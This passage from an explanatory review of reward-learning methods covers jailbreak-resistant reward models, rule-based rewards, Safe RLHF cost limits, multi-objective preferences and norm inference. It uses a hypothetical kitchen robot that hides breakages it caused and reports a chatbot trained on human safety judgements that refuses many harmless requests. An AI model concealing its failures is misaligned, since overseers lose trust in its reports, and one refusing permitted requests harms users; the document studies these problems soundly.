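| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from the researchers' own method, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might get a very high score for helpfulness and a very low one for harmlessness. The cautious version scores each response by the bottom of its range, so it avoids such answers. The version without this caution did worse than the ordinary reward model, scoring harmful answers higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks.

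The bottom of the range is still one number per response, so it is a scalar reward. But a designer has to choose how cautious to be, and using only the bottom of the range gives a lot of weight to whoever objects most strongly. The tests covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### Instructions and rare breaches

Raters given vague instructions may fill the gaps with their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters at OpenAI who compared responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some raters preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

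More precise instructions to raters make the designer responsible for some of the trade-off again. Mu and colleagues give the example of a seven-point scale for rating responses to requests that a chatbot should refuse. A brief, apologetic refusal gets 7 points and loses 1 for each fault, such as a judgemental remark. An answer with forbidden content gets 1, so a refusal would need six faults to score as badly. The researchers have already decided how serious each fault is, and the raters only apply their rule.

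The comparisons can also miss rare breaches. If the kitchen robot hides a breakage on one evening in 10,000, and its owners compare 5,000 random pairs of evenings, there is about a 37% chance that none of the recordings shows a hidden breakage. The reward model would then have to score hidden breakages by extrapolating from other cases.

A designer can look for breaches on purpose, but must then decide which kinds to look for. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons in three rounds for *Safe RLHF*. As their chatbot learned to handle most safety-related prompts, they had people attack it to find new weaknesses. Mu and colleagues used an automatic filter to help assemble 6,700 conversations, which included dangerous requests and harmless ones that looked similar.

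### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Someone who asks how to become a serial killer might receive either detailed instructions or a refusal. Raters who have to say which response is better overall must each weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues avoided this by asking for separate rankings, in which the instructions rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. Raters also marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories.

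The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness data trains a cost model, which gives unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Since this is hard to guarantee, the researchers limit the average cost instead. The chatbot maximises

helpfulness − λ × cost,

and the training program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. People choose the limit, and the program finds the penalty. At any moment, the chatbot is still maximising a single number, but its weights change during training.

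The limit has no obvious meaning because its units come from the cost model. The average cost can also meet the limit while individual responses seriously breach it. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to check how many harmful responses it allows in practice, and how bad they are.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and report that human evaluators then found it more helpful and less harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results on both measures with separate judgements than with a single preference. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit.

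### Writing the rules down

If researchers have to write detailed rules for raters anyway, a language model could apply the rules for them. Mu and colleagues break their rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". A second model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

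where each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is its weight.

The researchers use a program to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For each request that the chatbot should refuse, they generate several responses, such as a good refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer with forbidden content. The program then finds weights that make the total reward rank these responses in the right order. If the helpfulness score is 3 for the forbidden answer and 0 for the good refusal, the rules have to give the refusal over 3 points more than the forbidden answer.

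This gives designers some of what they wanted, because the program works out the numbers from a ranking they supply. It also needs few human labels. The researchers labelled 518 responses, while Sparrow, an earlier system that also used rules, relied on more than 14,000 labelled conversations. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the chatbot trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety judgements and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The second was about as safe as the first but refused many more harmless requests.

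The results depend on how accurately the second model judges the statements. The largest model the researchers tried was right 93.6% of the time on their labelled examples, and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers also assume that the relevant people have already agreed which requests are unsafe and how the chatbot should respond. How to reach that agreement is outside the scope of their work, so they don't answer the hardest part of the relocation objection.

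Rubric-based rewards use a similar approach to judge quality as well as safety. A model checks each response against a list of criteria, and a formula combines the results. EvoIdeator, for example, uses nine criteria for scientific ideas. People choose the criteria and their priorities before training. They also have to check that the formula respects those priorities, which EvoIdeator's formula didn't.

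### Learning several rewards

In *LEMUR*, Adikari and colleagues train a separate reward model for each of several "teachers", using that teacher's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. One teacher might want a simulated robot to run fast, while another wants it to save energy. The program then trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers' rewards, and people choose between them afterwards.

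In most of the experiments, the teachers were programs with known preferences. Each made 3,900 comparisons by default, but 260 were enough to produce adequate policies in a test with a running robot. The method still worked when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. In a test with human teachers, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes.

Adikari and colleagues found that agents trained on pooled feedback, or on the average of the learned rewards, made almost no progress. However, they scored each method by its best policy for each teacher, and the pooled and averaged agents had only one policy each. A set with one fast policy and one slow policy can score well on this measure even if it contains no good compromise.

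The comparison with PbMORL, an earlier method that also produces six policies, is fairer. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied a set of policies is. On a hopping robot, *LEMUR* reached a hypervolume of 3.67 million and PbMORL 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation.

The main version also requires more from teachers than a simple preference. Each comparison comes with weights for features of the behaviour, such as speed and energy use, and the teacher answers according to them. A program can do this easily, but a person who could do it reliably might not need to learn the reward from comparisons. The researchers also tested a version without these weights and report that it still found good compromises.

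Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that methods like *LEMUR* avoid the main difficulty by asking about one objective at a time. In their own method, a rater sees two episodes and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Programs usually discard pairs that a rater can't decide between, but this method treats "incomparable" as evidence that objectives conflict.

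The model generalises Bradley–Terry by giving each possible answer a score. With two objectives, the score for "the first is better" is half the sum of the first option's advantages, and the score for "incomparable" grows with how much those advantages differ. Suppose one route is better than another by 3 for speed and worse by 3 for safety. With one choice of the model's settings, the rater answers "incomparable" with a probability of about 94%. If the route is better by 3 on both, the rater prefers it with a probability of about 84%.

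Learning a separate reward for each objective could represent a judge who thinks neither justice nor mercy should come first, which a single reward can't do. But it makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex training loss, so a program may settle on a poor solution. The designer also has to specify the number of objectives, and people still have to choose a policy after the program has learned the rewards.

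*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) handles disagreement with a probability distribution over rewards. During training, an agent produces several responses and gets credit for the best one under each reward. This encourages a chatbot to offer a variety of good answers when it isn't clear what a user wants.

It is less suitable for a norm about a shared space. Suppose the clinic gives the staff's reward a probability of 60% and the patients' reward 40%, and the robot produces two responses at a time. The best policy is then to park in the corridor on 60% of days. Patients can't get past the robot on those days, even if it left the corridor clear the day before.

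### Inferring norms from what people avoid

People often follow norms without being able to list them, so a program might also learn norms from people's behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to separate rules everyone follows from preferences that differ between people. Its simulated experts cross a grid to reach a goal. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none may enter water. The program is given 20 routes that aren't labelled by the kind of expert that produced them.

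The program forbids a square if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable, and the designer sets the threshold for what is sufficient. Suppose there are four equally good routes, and the experts never take the one through a certain square. Forbidding that square raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/4 to 1/3, which makes a set of 20 demonstrations about 315 times as probable. The program would forbid the square at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 2, and the researchers tested both values.

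On a 5 × 5 grid, the method's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But separating the experts' preferences accounted for little of this improvement. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, a version that assumed only one kind of expert had an error of 0.0267, and the full version had 0.0233. The method also forbade some harmless squares because nobody had visited them, and it can't learn norms that people sometimes break, such as speed limits. The designer also has to specify the number of expert types.

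Duties that follow a breach are even harder to learn from demonstrations. If every courier in the demonstrations avoids damaging the door, no demonstration shows what a courier should do after damaging it. The designer would have to include demonstrations by couriers who make mistakes and then behave well.

### What people supply, and when

| Method | Before or during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
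| Ordinary RLHF | Raters, instructions and comparisons | – |
| Dai and colleagues | Harm categories, separate rankings, safety labels and a cost limit | Checks on what the limit allows |
| Mu and colleagues | Agreed rules, an order of responses and a few labels | – |
| Rubric-based rewards | Criteria, priorities and a formula | – |
| Adikari and colleagues | Comparisons from each teacher | A choice of policy |
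| Drago and colleagues | The number of objectives and comparisons, including "incomparable" | A choice of policy |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | A distribution over rewards | – |
| Shah and colleagues | Demonstrations, the number of expert types and a threshold | – |

In most of these methods, people judge single episodes or responses. This works well for the robot that hides a broken glass, because the recording shows both the breakage and the robot's failure to report it. It works less well for the reception robot that must treat tenants and guests alike, because a rater who watches a single greeting will see nothing wrong. Somebody has to compare recordings of tenants and guests.
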